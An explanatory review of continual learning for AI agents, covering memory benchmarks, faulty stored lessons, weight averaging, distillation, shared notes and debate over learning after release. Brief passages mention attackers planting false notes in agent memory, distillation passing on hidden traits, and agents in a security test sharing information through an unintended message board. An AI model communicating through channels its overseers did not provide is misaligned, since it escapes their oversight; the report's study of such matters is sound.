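*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on assignments that build on each other. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice of known faults for customers. The work passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

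The researchers ran seventeen combinations of model and scaffold through all the tasks in order, letting each agent keep its notes between tasks. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, agents that failed a level could see which broad category of the checklist they had failed and try once more. Claude Code with Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across the seventeen combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

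This improvement does not measure lasting learning. A student who is told which part of an exam went wrong and then retakes it will often score higher, even if they remember nothing the next day. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would take another run that resets the agent's memory before each task.

The pass rates at successive levels are also hard to interpret. In the second run, Opus 5 passed the first level of 103 tasks and the second level of 66% of those. Among the tasks that reached each later level, it passed 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. Learning from earlier levels might raise the later pass rates, but so might selection, since only tasks that suit the agent get that far, and the longer checklists at later levels might lower them. The benchmark is better evidence of how much professional work agents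 can complete than of how much they learn from it.

It does show that the scaffold matters a lot. The researchers ran six models in two general-purpose agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second attempt allowed, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the programs differ in more than their memory, so the gap can't all be attributed to better notes.

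Whether memory helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks, which did not guarantee any overlap, with linked sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which parts of earlier solutions were deliberately reusable later. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the linked sequences showed clearer differences in how well each design took in new lessons. On ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A company that tests a memory system on a random mix of tasks could therefore miss most of its benefit, though it should not expect the gains seen on linked sequences if its real work is also a random mix.

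*ContinualSkillBench* has a similar design, with 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains. Agents generally performed better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, but the improvement varied widely by model and domain.

### How stored lessons go wrong

In the furniture task, an agent received a single overall score for its sales forecasts, 0.945 out of 1. It concluded that it had overestimated several products in New York, including king-size bed frames, and changed its forecast for the frames to almost no growth over five years. The next score was 0.936. The agent then concluded that it had underestimated the frames, and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Neither score contained any information specific to bed frames, so both conclusions were guesses, but the agent acted on each as if it were a fact.

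Such errors are common enough to count. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, examined the stores of four memory systems after part of three *Continual Learning Bench* tasks. They split each store into single claims, removed one claim at a time, and measured the effect on later problems. The contribution of a claim *a* to a store *A* is

Δ(a) = average of [score with A − score with A but without a],

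over the later problems for which the system would have shown the agent that claim. They counted a claim as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for Δ was entirely below zero. Between 12% and 33% of claims were harmful. Mem0 had the lowest rates, at 12–13%, while two systems that write skills, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, had rates of 26–33%. Some claims relied on information that the agent would not have next time, some did not fit the later problems, and some had gone out of date. The experiment used one fairly small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rates may differ for stronger ones. Attackers can also plant false notes, but these errors came from the agents' own ordinary work.

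Outdated beliefs are hard to correct because the agent often has no warning that anything has changed. *Continual Learning Bench* found that agents commonly repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a new level starts without announcement, and notes that were right for the last level can mislead the agent on the next.

An agent can also ignore a relevant note. In the survival task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients in each of twenty clinical studies. The fifteenth study did not measure the variables that define most of these groups, so the agent decided that 28 of them did not apply and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored almost nothing, although some earlier studies had measured those variables and its notepad had relevant content from them.

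A correct lesson can do damage if the agent applies it too widely. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a series of faulty programs from nine families, each needing a different kind of repair. In eight runs, the agent learned a rule for boundary errors, such as stopping one item too early in a list. The rule raised its score on that family by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agent also used the rule on every other family, and its score fell by 0.461 on one of them and by 0.234 on another. The rule lowered the overall score in six of the eight runs, which a test limited to boundary errors would not have shown.

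### Waiting for more evidence

Huang and Ma's remedy, RIKA, separates writing a claim from trusting it. If the agent inspects a database and sees that a certain column holds the order amounts, the output confirms the claim and RIKA can use it straight away. If the agent infers from a few records that pending orders never count towards revenue, RIKA stores the claim but does not show it to the agent yet. After each batch of about five problems, it updates a running count:

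new evidence count = old count + supporting evidence − opposing evidence.

The agent sees an inferred claim only after its support count reaches three. If a contradiction lowers the count from three to two, the claim goes back to waiting, and RIKA deletes it if the count stays below three for three batches in a row. The agent gathers this evidence during its normal work, so nobody has to set up extra tests.

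On the six *Continual Learning Bench* tasks, RIKA had the highest overall score with all four models Huang and Ma tested. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.183 for full history, 0.140 for Mem0 and 0.067 for ACE. With the other three models, it led the best alternative by 0.046 to 0.081. But it scored highest in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task. On the radio task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it scored 0.234, compared with 0.518 for full history.

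The waiting period seems to account for part of the advantage. In the database task with the same model, RIKA's score fell from 0.281 to 0.225 when it trusted every claim immediately, but only to 0.265 when it made every claim wait.

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) presents KEEL, which uses a similar principle but treats successes and failures differently. An automatic checker tests several properties of the agent's work. KEEL turns behaviour that passes these checks into skills, and failures into lessons about what to inspect or avoid. Each claim in a skill starts as provisional, or as a draft if the evidence is weak. Later success can confirm the claim. If direct evidence contradicts it, KEEL hides it from the agent but keeps it on file so people can see why it was dropped.

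Fan and colleagues tested it on SkillFlow, a set of 166 tasks in 20 families, with the tasks in each family getting steadily harder.

| Model | Pass rate without memory | Pass rate with KEEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% |

SkillFlow's own method for writing skills raised Opus 4.6's pass rate only to 53.6%. On the first task of each family, before there was anything to remember, that method and KEEL had the same pass rate. From the second task to the eighth, KEEL's pass rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than that of agents without memory. This timing is good evidence that experience caused the improvement. Lessons from failures also helped more than skills from successes. With Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 63.9% with lessons alone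 and 59.0% with skills alone.

The result for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, shows that an agent can do worse with memory than without it. Haiku may have drawn poor lessons or been unable to use good ones. KEEL also raised Opus 4.6's cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the smaller differences, such as GPT-5.4's gain of seven tasks, could be luck.

### Matching lessons to tasks

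KEEL avoids the problem with the boundary rule by keeping a separate store for each family of tasks. To test how much this separation matters, Cheng and colleagues kept the same eight rules and changed only where the agent used them. The agent averaged 0.775 with no learning, 0.713 when it used the boundary rule everywhere, and 0.816 when it used the rule only on boundary errors.

In a longer test, the agent learned over twelve rounds, with the families in 27 different random orders. A new skill had to pass tests before the agent could keep it. The average score was 0.848 with separate skills for each family, 0.785 with one shared skill, and 0.793 with no learning. The agent kept 63 skills, and none lowered its next overall score. It returned 17 times to a family for which it already had a skill, but no proposed replacement passed the tests, so it never improved an existing skill.

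Those strict tests limited how much the agent improved. With a looser rule for accepting skills, its score on a final set of problems rose from 0.862 to 0.953, although 11 of the 287 updates it accepted caused an immediate loss. Which rule is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. A firm might accept an occasional worse draft of a report in return for faster learning, but not an occasional corrupted database.

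GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, gained almost nothing from the method. It scored 0.909 without learning and 0.914 with separate skills, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It could already do most of the repairs, so it had little left to learn. This kind of test provides little evidence about knowledge that no model could have from training, such as a quirk in how one firm builds its software.

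In the main test, the researchers also told the agent which family each problem belonged to. When a trained program had to guess the family, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. Of the 46 skills the agent accepted, 14 made it worse at some other family. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong skill on the final problems, it scored 0.686, compared with 0.764 with no learned skill, so an agent that cannot tell which skill applies may do better to use none. Requests to an assistant at work rarely come with clear categories, and a single request may involve several kinds of work.

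## How does what one system has learned reach another?

A system can pass on what it has learned by sending its weights, by producing outputs for another model to imitate, or by writing text for other systems to read. Copies of one model can use all of these routes. Models from different developers usually can't combine their weights, so they depend on outputs and text. Sending weights moves far more data than the other routes, but not necessarily more knowledge.

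### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital systems have a large advantage over people because they can share knowledge through their weights. This is possible, he says, because any number of digital computers can run exactly the same network, although they use a lot of energy and require precise manufacture. A system that exploits the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, can use far less energy, but what it learns works only on that hardware. Another such system has to learn by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

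In an interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton explains how copies of a digital neural network can share what they learn. A thousand copies start with the same weights, and each reads a different part of the internet. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to absorb what it has just read. All the copies then change their weights by the average of these amounts. The identical start matters because it gives each connection the same role in every copy.

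*Hinton*, a summary of one of these lectures, puts the content of a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

10¹² × 16 = 16 trillion bits,

or two terabytes. That equals 160 billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say them all, while a data link carrying 100 gigabits per second could send the weights in under three minutes. Hinton's own figure is lower. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes an estimate of around a trillion bits for a trillion connections.

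Developers already train large models in roughly this way, with many processors working on different data and combining their weight changes. But this happens before release, and frozen copies have no weight changes to average. Cursor's central training of Composer has a similar effect after release.

### Why bits sent are not knowledge gained

If a copy learned nothing between two exchanges and sent all its weights again, it would still send 16 trillion bits, all of which the other copies would already have. The figure measures the size of the message, which depends on the size of the network and hardly at all on what it has learned.

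In information theory, the less a receiver expects a message, the more information it carries. A message to which the receiver gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. Hinton uses a similar idea to explain how people learn from speech, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). A listener learns little from the last word of "fish and chips", but would learn much more from the last word of "fish and cucumber". If the listener gave "chips" a probability of one half and "cucumber" one in a thousand, "chips" would carry 1 bit and "cucumber" about 10.

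Even this doesn't measure usefulness, because a random string as long as the folder lesson would be more surprising but useless. The lesson fits in a sentence, but an engineer who hears it might also work out the cause of two or three other strange errors.

Much of what different copies learn also overlaps. Ten thousand copies each handling a day of ordinary coding questions will mostly encounter the same few hundred problems. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page reports Hinton's view that digital copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, and that this is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Taken at face value, those figures make the copies' advantage in sharing about a thousand times larger than their advantage in knowledge.

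### Averaging the weights

In 2016, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging, which let phones improve a shared model without uploading their users' data. A server sends the current weights to a group of phones. Each phone trains its copy on local data and returns the new weights, and the server combines them:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k.

Here w_k is the weights from copy *k*, n_k is the number of examples that copy trained on, and *n* is the total across all copies. The server sends out the average, and the cycle repeats.

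Suppose two copies start with a certain weight at 0.50. The first trains on 300 examples and raises it to 0.58, while the second trains on 100 examples and lowers it to 0.46. The new shared value is

(300/400) × 0.58 + (100/400) × 0.46 = 0.55.

If each copy takes only one step of ordinary gradient descent, this average is exactly what a single model would reach by taking one such step on all 400 examples. With more steps, the match becomes approximate, because each copy computes its later steps from weights that its own earlier steps have changed.

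Averaging favours lessons that many copies have learned. Suppose a thousand copies have equal amounts of data, and only one has encountered the folder error. If that copy raises a weight by 0.08 and the others don't change it, the average rises by 0.00008. The lecture summary *Hinton* gives the example of 10,000 copies that each take a different course, average their weights, and then all know every course. The copies would need many rounds of studying and averaging to achieve this, so that the small changes from each course could add up without the other courses cancelling them.

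Phones have slow connections, so McMahan and colleagues let each copy do a lot of training between exchanges. Developers who train across distant data centres have the same problem. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, has each group of processors take hundreds of training steps before sharing anything. DiLoCo then averages the groups' total changes and uses the result as the direction for one larger step. With eight groups, it trained a language model as well as the standard method while communicating 500 times less.

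Later versions sent even less data. Streaming DiLoCo, from January 2025, exchanges one part of the network at a time while training continues, and compresses each value to 4 bits. It reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. SparseLoCo, from later that year, sends only the largest 1–3% of the changes, at 2 bits each, and saves the rest for later exchanges. It did slightly better than uncompressed DiLoCo. These results are evidence that the other copies need little of the data in a full exchange of weights.

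These systems train models on prepared text. For deployed assistants to use averaging, each copy would need its own trainable weights and enough computation to update them during or after its work. Memory is one obstacle. *Modern GLOM* (2026), a proposal for a network that recognises objects and their parts, notes that replicating networks on one processor soon fills its memory, and that feeding many inputs through a single copy avoids this. Providers may find it simpler to collect the experience and train centrally, unless customers refuse to let the data leave their machines. Even if the data stays there, someone might recover examples from the weights, as ReCL does.

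### Merging models that trained apart

A developer can also train several models separately and combine them once at the end. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that this can work when the models start from the same trained model. They fine-tuned one image model many times with different settings and averaged the weights of the resulting models to make what they called a "model soup". The soup was often more accurate than the best individual model and took no more computation to run.

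A related method, task arithmetic, combines different skills. It subtracts the original weights θ₀ from each fine-tuned version θ_k, then adds the differences back together:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ Σ (θ_k − θ₀),

where λ sets how strongly to apply them. If one version learned French law by raising a weight by 0.3 and another learned chemistry by lowering the same weight by 0.3, the sum is zero and both lose that change. Some merging methods resolve such conflicts by keeping only the direction that has more support, which sacrifices part of the other skill.

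Merging fails badly when the models have no common starting point, even if they have the same design and behave identically. For example, consider two networks that each have two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden units, and should output 3*a* + *b*. In network A, the first hidden unit copies *a*, the second copies *b*, and the output is three times the first plus the second. In network B, the first hidden unit copies *b*, the second copies *a*, and the output weights are swapped to match. Both networks give the correct output. But averaging their weights makes both hidden units compute (*a* + *b*)/2, which loses the distinction between the inputs. Both output weights become 2, so the merged network outputs 2*a* + 2*b* instead of 3*a* + *b*.

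A real network has thousands of units in each layer, and training from different random weights will almost never put the same feature in the same place. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks that recognised handwritten digits, and the average did better than either one when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse when they had started from different ones. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues later reduced the problem by rearranging one network's units to match the other's before averaging, which worked well for some wide image networks. This method requires both models to have the same layers, so it helps little with language models of different designs.

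Averaging two models' weights can fail even when both models started from the same one, because the midpoint between their weights can have a high loss even if both models have a low loss. For example, if the loss as a function of one weight is (w² − 1)², then w = 1 and w = −1 both have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Brief fine-tuning usually leaves related models close enough for averaging to work. After months of training on different customers' work, their weights may have moved too far apart, so a developer who wants to keep averaging the copies has to bring their weights back together regularly.

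### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation avoids this problem because the student never receives the teacher's weights. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the student to give similar answers. If the teacher gives each possible next token *y* the probability p(y) and the student gives it q(y), the student minimises

−Σ p(y) log q(y),

averaged over all the positions in the text. This is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

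The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its chosen answer. In 2015, Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean distilled a network that recognised handwritten digits, and left every 3 out of the student's training images. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits still showed which ones looked somewhat like a 3. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

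An outside company often sees only the text a model produces, not the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of text can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas the full set of probabilities contains 100,000 numbers. Many of those numbers are close to zero and easy to predict, so the difference in useful information is smaller than the difference in size. *Modern GLOM*, citing Hinton, describes sharing weights as a much higher-bandwidth method than distillation, and the limited information in text is part of the reason.

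The student can have a completely different design from its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) transferred knowledge from ordinary neural networks to networks made of logic gates, which run efficiently on simple hardware. On a diabetes dataset, the distilled logic network had roughly half as many gates as one trained directly, and its accuracy was 1.8% higher. On most of the datasets, distillation made little difference to size. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a method that inspects a trained network's weights and, if the network is in effect computing a decision tree, writes out the tree. People could then read the tree, although nobody expects a large language model to reduce to a small one.

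In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported a large gain from distillation. It trained smaller models released by Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solved 47.0%, and its training needed more computation.

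Companies also train on rivals' outputs without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Providers can limit the practice by blocking such accounts or hiding a model's reasoning, but they can't fully prevent it because customers need to see the answers they pay for.

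Imitation has limits. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style so well that human raters thought them nearly as good. But the models barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, except on tasks the training examples covered. DeepSeek's later success suggests that detailed reasoning from a strong teacher transfers much better than short answers. Coverage still matters, because a student would learn the folder lesson only if some prompt led the teacher to mention it. Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text, which is a safety concern.

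### Deciding which agents share a memory

The difficulty in sharing written lessons between agents is deciding which agents should see which lessons. A company's agents may handle customer complaints, databases and sales forecasts, so most of a single shared record would be irrelevant to each of them.

In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta tested a way to sort what agents learn into separate memories. They wanted to deliberately reproduce a kind of sharing that agents in an OpenAI security test had developed on their own through an unintended message board. Before an agent starts a problem, a language model called the router reads the problem and a short description of each existing group of past work, then assigns the problem to one of those groups or creates a new one. Each group has its own memory, and the system adds text from it to the agent's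 context window. Afterwards, the system updates only that group's memory. The agents themselves don't need to be modified.

When the router creates a group, it also chooses one of five kinds of memory. One keeps a full history of past attempts. Another, ReasoningBank, extracts up to three strategies or warnings from each attempt. The other three keep statistical models: one for repeated numerical results such as sales, one for survival curves, and one for tracking objects such as radio transmitters from noisy measurements.

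The test had 398 tasks. Of these, 301 came from *Continual Learning Bench*, including its poker, database and sales problems, and 97 were conversations with simulated bank customers. Philip and colleagues mixed the different kinds of task but kept the tasks within each kind in their original order. They didn't tell the router which kind each task was. They ran the whole sequence five times with each of four models. In the table, the maximum score is 1, and for the *Continual Learning Bench* tasks, 0 is the score of a reference model without memory.

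| Model | No memory | One history for all tasks | Router, histories only | Router, five kinds of memory | Grouping fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 | 0.408 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.284 |

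The full router system beat the single history by 15–30% of the maximum score and cost 65–72% less. Earlier, when *Continual Learning Bench* ran each kind of task separately, a plain full history was the best memory overall. With the tasks mixed together, a full history barely helped, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no memory.

Most of the improvement came from separating the histories. Choosing the kind of memory added between 0.002 and 0.076 to the score and sometimes lowered the cost. On the sales task, Opus 5 scored about the same with the wider choice of memory types at roughly a third of the cost. Routing didn't consistently help a system that used ReasoningBank alone, perhaps because ReasoningBank already retrieves lessons from the most similar past request.

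The comparison with the single history somewhat favors the router. The single history could hold 100,000 tokens, while each of the router's groups had its own history of up to 100,000. The router system could therefore store more in total, although an agent never saw more than one group's history at a time. Some of the gain may come from this extra storage. A company would still benefit from it, since a model's context window is limited and disk space is cheap.

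The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers used their knowledge of each task's origin to choose the groups and memories. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the router came within 0.014 of these results. It fell further short with Gemini and Opus 4.7, partly because they often chose ReasoningBank for coding tasks when a full history worked better. The seven kinds of task, which include poker hands and bank complaints, are also easy to distinguish. Two coding requests from different firms might look the same but need opposite advice.

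Philip and colleagues ran the tasks one after another, and each run used a single model for everything. The experiment therefore shows that later runs can benefit from earlier ones, but it doesn't test many agents writing to a memory at once or one model using another's memory.

### Moving notes between models

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested that last possibility directly. They work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the shared memory system used in the experiment. They used the same 97 banking tasks, in which an agent can search about 700 policy documents and must leave the bank's database in the correct state. Each agent attempted every task four times, each in a new simulated conversation.

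In the main condition, after an agent failed a task, it received the verified list of correct actions and wrote a rule for the memory store, in the form "when this situation arises, do this". Mistral Large, an open-weight model, built one store this way, and Claude Sonnet 5 built another. Tablan and colleagues then froze both stores and had each model attempt the tasks using the other's store. The percentages are averages over all four attempts.

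| Model | No memory | Building its own store | Reading the other model's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's notes than with none. Even Sonnet, the stronger model, gained from Mistral's notes, because Mistral had solved seven tasks that Sonnet never solved unaided. Sonnet had solved 49 that Mistral never had. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at the tasks only the other had solved, though the estimate for Sonnet is very uncertain because it is based on only seven tasks.

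Mistral also did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. Timing explains part of the difference, since Mistral's own store was empty at first while Sonnet's was full from the start. But even on its fourth attempt, Mistral solved only 23 of the 97 tasks (23.7%) with its own store.

The stores contained rules that the models had written after seeing correct solutions to the same tasks. Tablan and colleagues argue that this is more than storing answers, because the customer's words change each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. That is a reasonable point, but the rules were narrow, and they transferred much better between models than between tasks. When an agent first attempted the later tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet the agent performed about as well as without memory.

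The feedback was also always correct, which favoured the method, and each condition ran only once. When Mistral was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate rose only from 6.4% to 10.3%, and Tablan and colleagues didn't test whether a store built from such feedback alone would help another model. They also cite MemCollab, a 2026 study in which one model's memory sometimes made another perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes reflected the first model's habits.

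*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) organised an agent's experience into four parts for a new agent to inherit: facts about the field, rules drawn from past failures, templates for successful methods, and an ordering of past cases from easy to hard. The tasks were to write analyses of technical problems, such as why a model's training had become unstable. The new agent scored 4.0 with a 100% success rate on all six kinds of task.

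Those perfect scores are weak evidence of how much was lost in the transfer, since the original agent had them too. The experience also came from the same six projects. A more informative test, on two tasks, removed one part at a time. Average scores fell to 3.0 without the facts, 3.2 without the ordering, 3.3 without the rules and 3.4 without the templates, compared with 2.9 for an agent that had only a general list of rules. Ma and colleagues used one model configuration for all the methods they compared, so their "new agent" appears to be a fresh copy of the same model. *Learning on the Job* is stronger evidence that notes can move between different models.

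### Comparing the routes

| Route | What is sent | Must the models match? | Can people read it? | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging weights | Weights or changes to them | Yes, with a recent common starting point | No | Lessons that few copies have learned |
| Merging separate models | Finished sets of weights | Yes, and they usually need a common ancestor | No | Skills that require conflicting changes |
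| Central training on pooled records | Records of work and feedback | No, but training works best on the model's own recent attempts | The records, but not the resulting weights | Rare or local lessons |
| Distillation | Outputs, sometimes with probabilities | No | The outputs, but not the resulting weights | Anything the prompts don't bring out |
| Shared notes and skills | Text or short programs | No, though some models use notes better | Yes | Details left out, and skills that are hard to describe |

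A shared note works well for a local fact like the folder lesson. A skill such as recognizing early that a line of research is unlikely to produce results would be much harder to write down, and might transfer better through model weights or many worked examples.

A developer could also combine the routes. Copies could share new lessons immediately as notes, and the developer could later train the useful ones into the weights by self-distillation, using the notes in place of feedback. Every copy would then have these lessons without using context for them, but people could no longer correct them by editing a line of text.

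## Does further AI progress depend on learning after release?

AI models improved a great deal in 2026 even though most developers froze the weights at release, so progress in general does not depend on continual learning. It is less clear whether a frozen model with good notes could take over a whole job or develop a new field of science. A system that can solve a famous mathematical problem may still be a poor colleague, so these are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

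### Progress with frozen models

In March 2025, the best models completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time its time horizon. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

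AI improved even more at mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Developers achieved most of these gains by replacing one frozen model with a better one.

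Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, argue in an interview with Sequoia Capital that training in advance must eventually fall short. Their reason, which they call the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Whatever a system learns beforehand is therefore a rough approximation, and the system has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. The internet also holds a finite amount of training data. Developers now add synthetic data, which computers generate, but Javed points out that people still have to decide which of it is any good. A developer who wanted a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to hire experts to work out what to simulate.

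The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulations and correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. But general methods have gone further for language models than his reply suggests. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data improved the first stage of training more than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, which takes no expertise in the subjects the text is about.

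Neither method can supply knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as a quirk in one firm's build or what a particular client dislikes. Sutton's argument is a convincing reason to think some learning has to happen on the spot, but a weaker reason to expect new releases to stop improving. So far, they have kept improving. If they stopped despite growing computing power and data, while a system that learned from use kept getting better, that would be good evidence that further progress depends on continual learning.

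### Can notes replace experience on the job?

Patel made a narrower case in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy interview transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Patel rated the models about "5/10" at these tasks, and they stayed at that level, whereas the podcast's human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about the audience and Patel's taste. Within a session, a model made useful suggestions once Patel had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but this improvement did not carry over to the next session. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

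The essay compares working with such a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play this way. Patel returned to the analogy in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, but there the students write the notes themselves and the line of students never ends. Patel claims that nothing they could write would let a beginner play well on the first try, and that many workplace skills are similar.

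Summaries have the same weakness on a smaller scale. After Claude Code condensed a long session, it often undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted the analogy in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) because a model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes at once, search far more, and build tools. Its user can also restart it from the same state as many times as they like. Mowshowitz was confident that enough attempts would produce a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The writing problem seemed easier still to Mowshowitz. If a few corrected paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. To stop Claude Code from undoing an improvement, a programmer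 could explain it in a code comment.

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, also thought the problem was in the systems around the models. Hardly anyone has put all the relevant background to their job into a form a model can read. An AI model estimated that everything Lambert had published on one newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some context windows. In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described something close to learning on the job. Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects, found a data-preparation step that had caused trouble two months earlier, and allowed for it in a new plan. Ball thought this kind of learning didn't require a breakthrough.

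The 2026 essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* works out how long notes might last. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the remaining space lasts

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then a new version may be available that can take over the notes and shorten them. If the notes total only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Longer documents would stay on disk for the model to open when it needs them.

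Frequent model releases also make weight updates less attractive. Mowshowitz argues that a firm which trains its own lessons into a model must repeat the training every few months or keep using an older version. The economist Samuel Hammond adds that in-context learning already has some of the effect of a weight update. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, and these change its later outputs much as different weights would. Hammond therefore expects little extra benefit from changing the weights, as long as companies keep releasing better models.

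These replies deal well with the problem of remembering facts and preferences. However, the calculation about space does not refute the saxophone argument, which is about skills that text cannot convey. The analogy is weak in another way, because Patel's students have never played, while a released model has had enormous amounts of practice at writing, programming and much else. The model may be more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who would benefit a lot from notes about the band's arrangements. The analogy is strongest for skills that a model didn't acquire in training and that people find hard to describe.

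Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave Patel a different reply in 2025. He argued that people at work notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could in principle do the same for a model. He thought models were worse at this because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused partway through, so better learning would not have helped much yet. This second argument is weaker now that models can complete much longer tasks. If they still can't do whole jobs, poor learning is a more likely explanation than it was before.

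Recent tests do not settle whether further AI progress depends on learning after release, because a low score on a work assignment doesn't show whether the model lacked experience of the workplace or was weak in some other way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real assignments from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the group's work.

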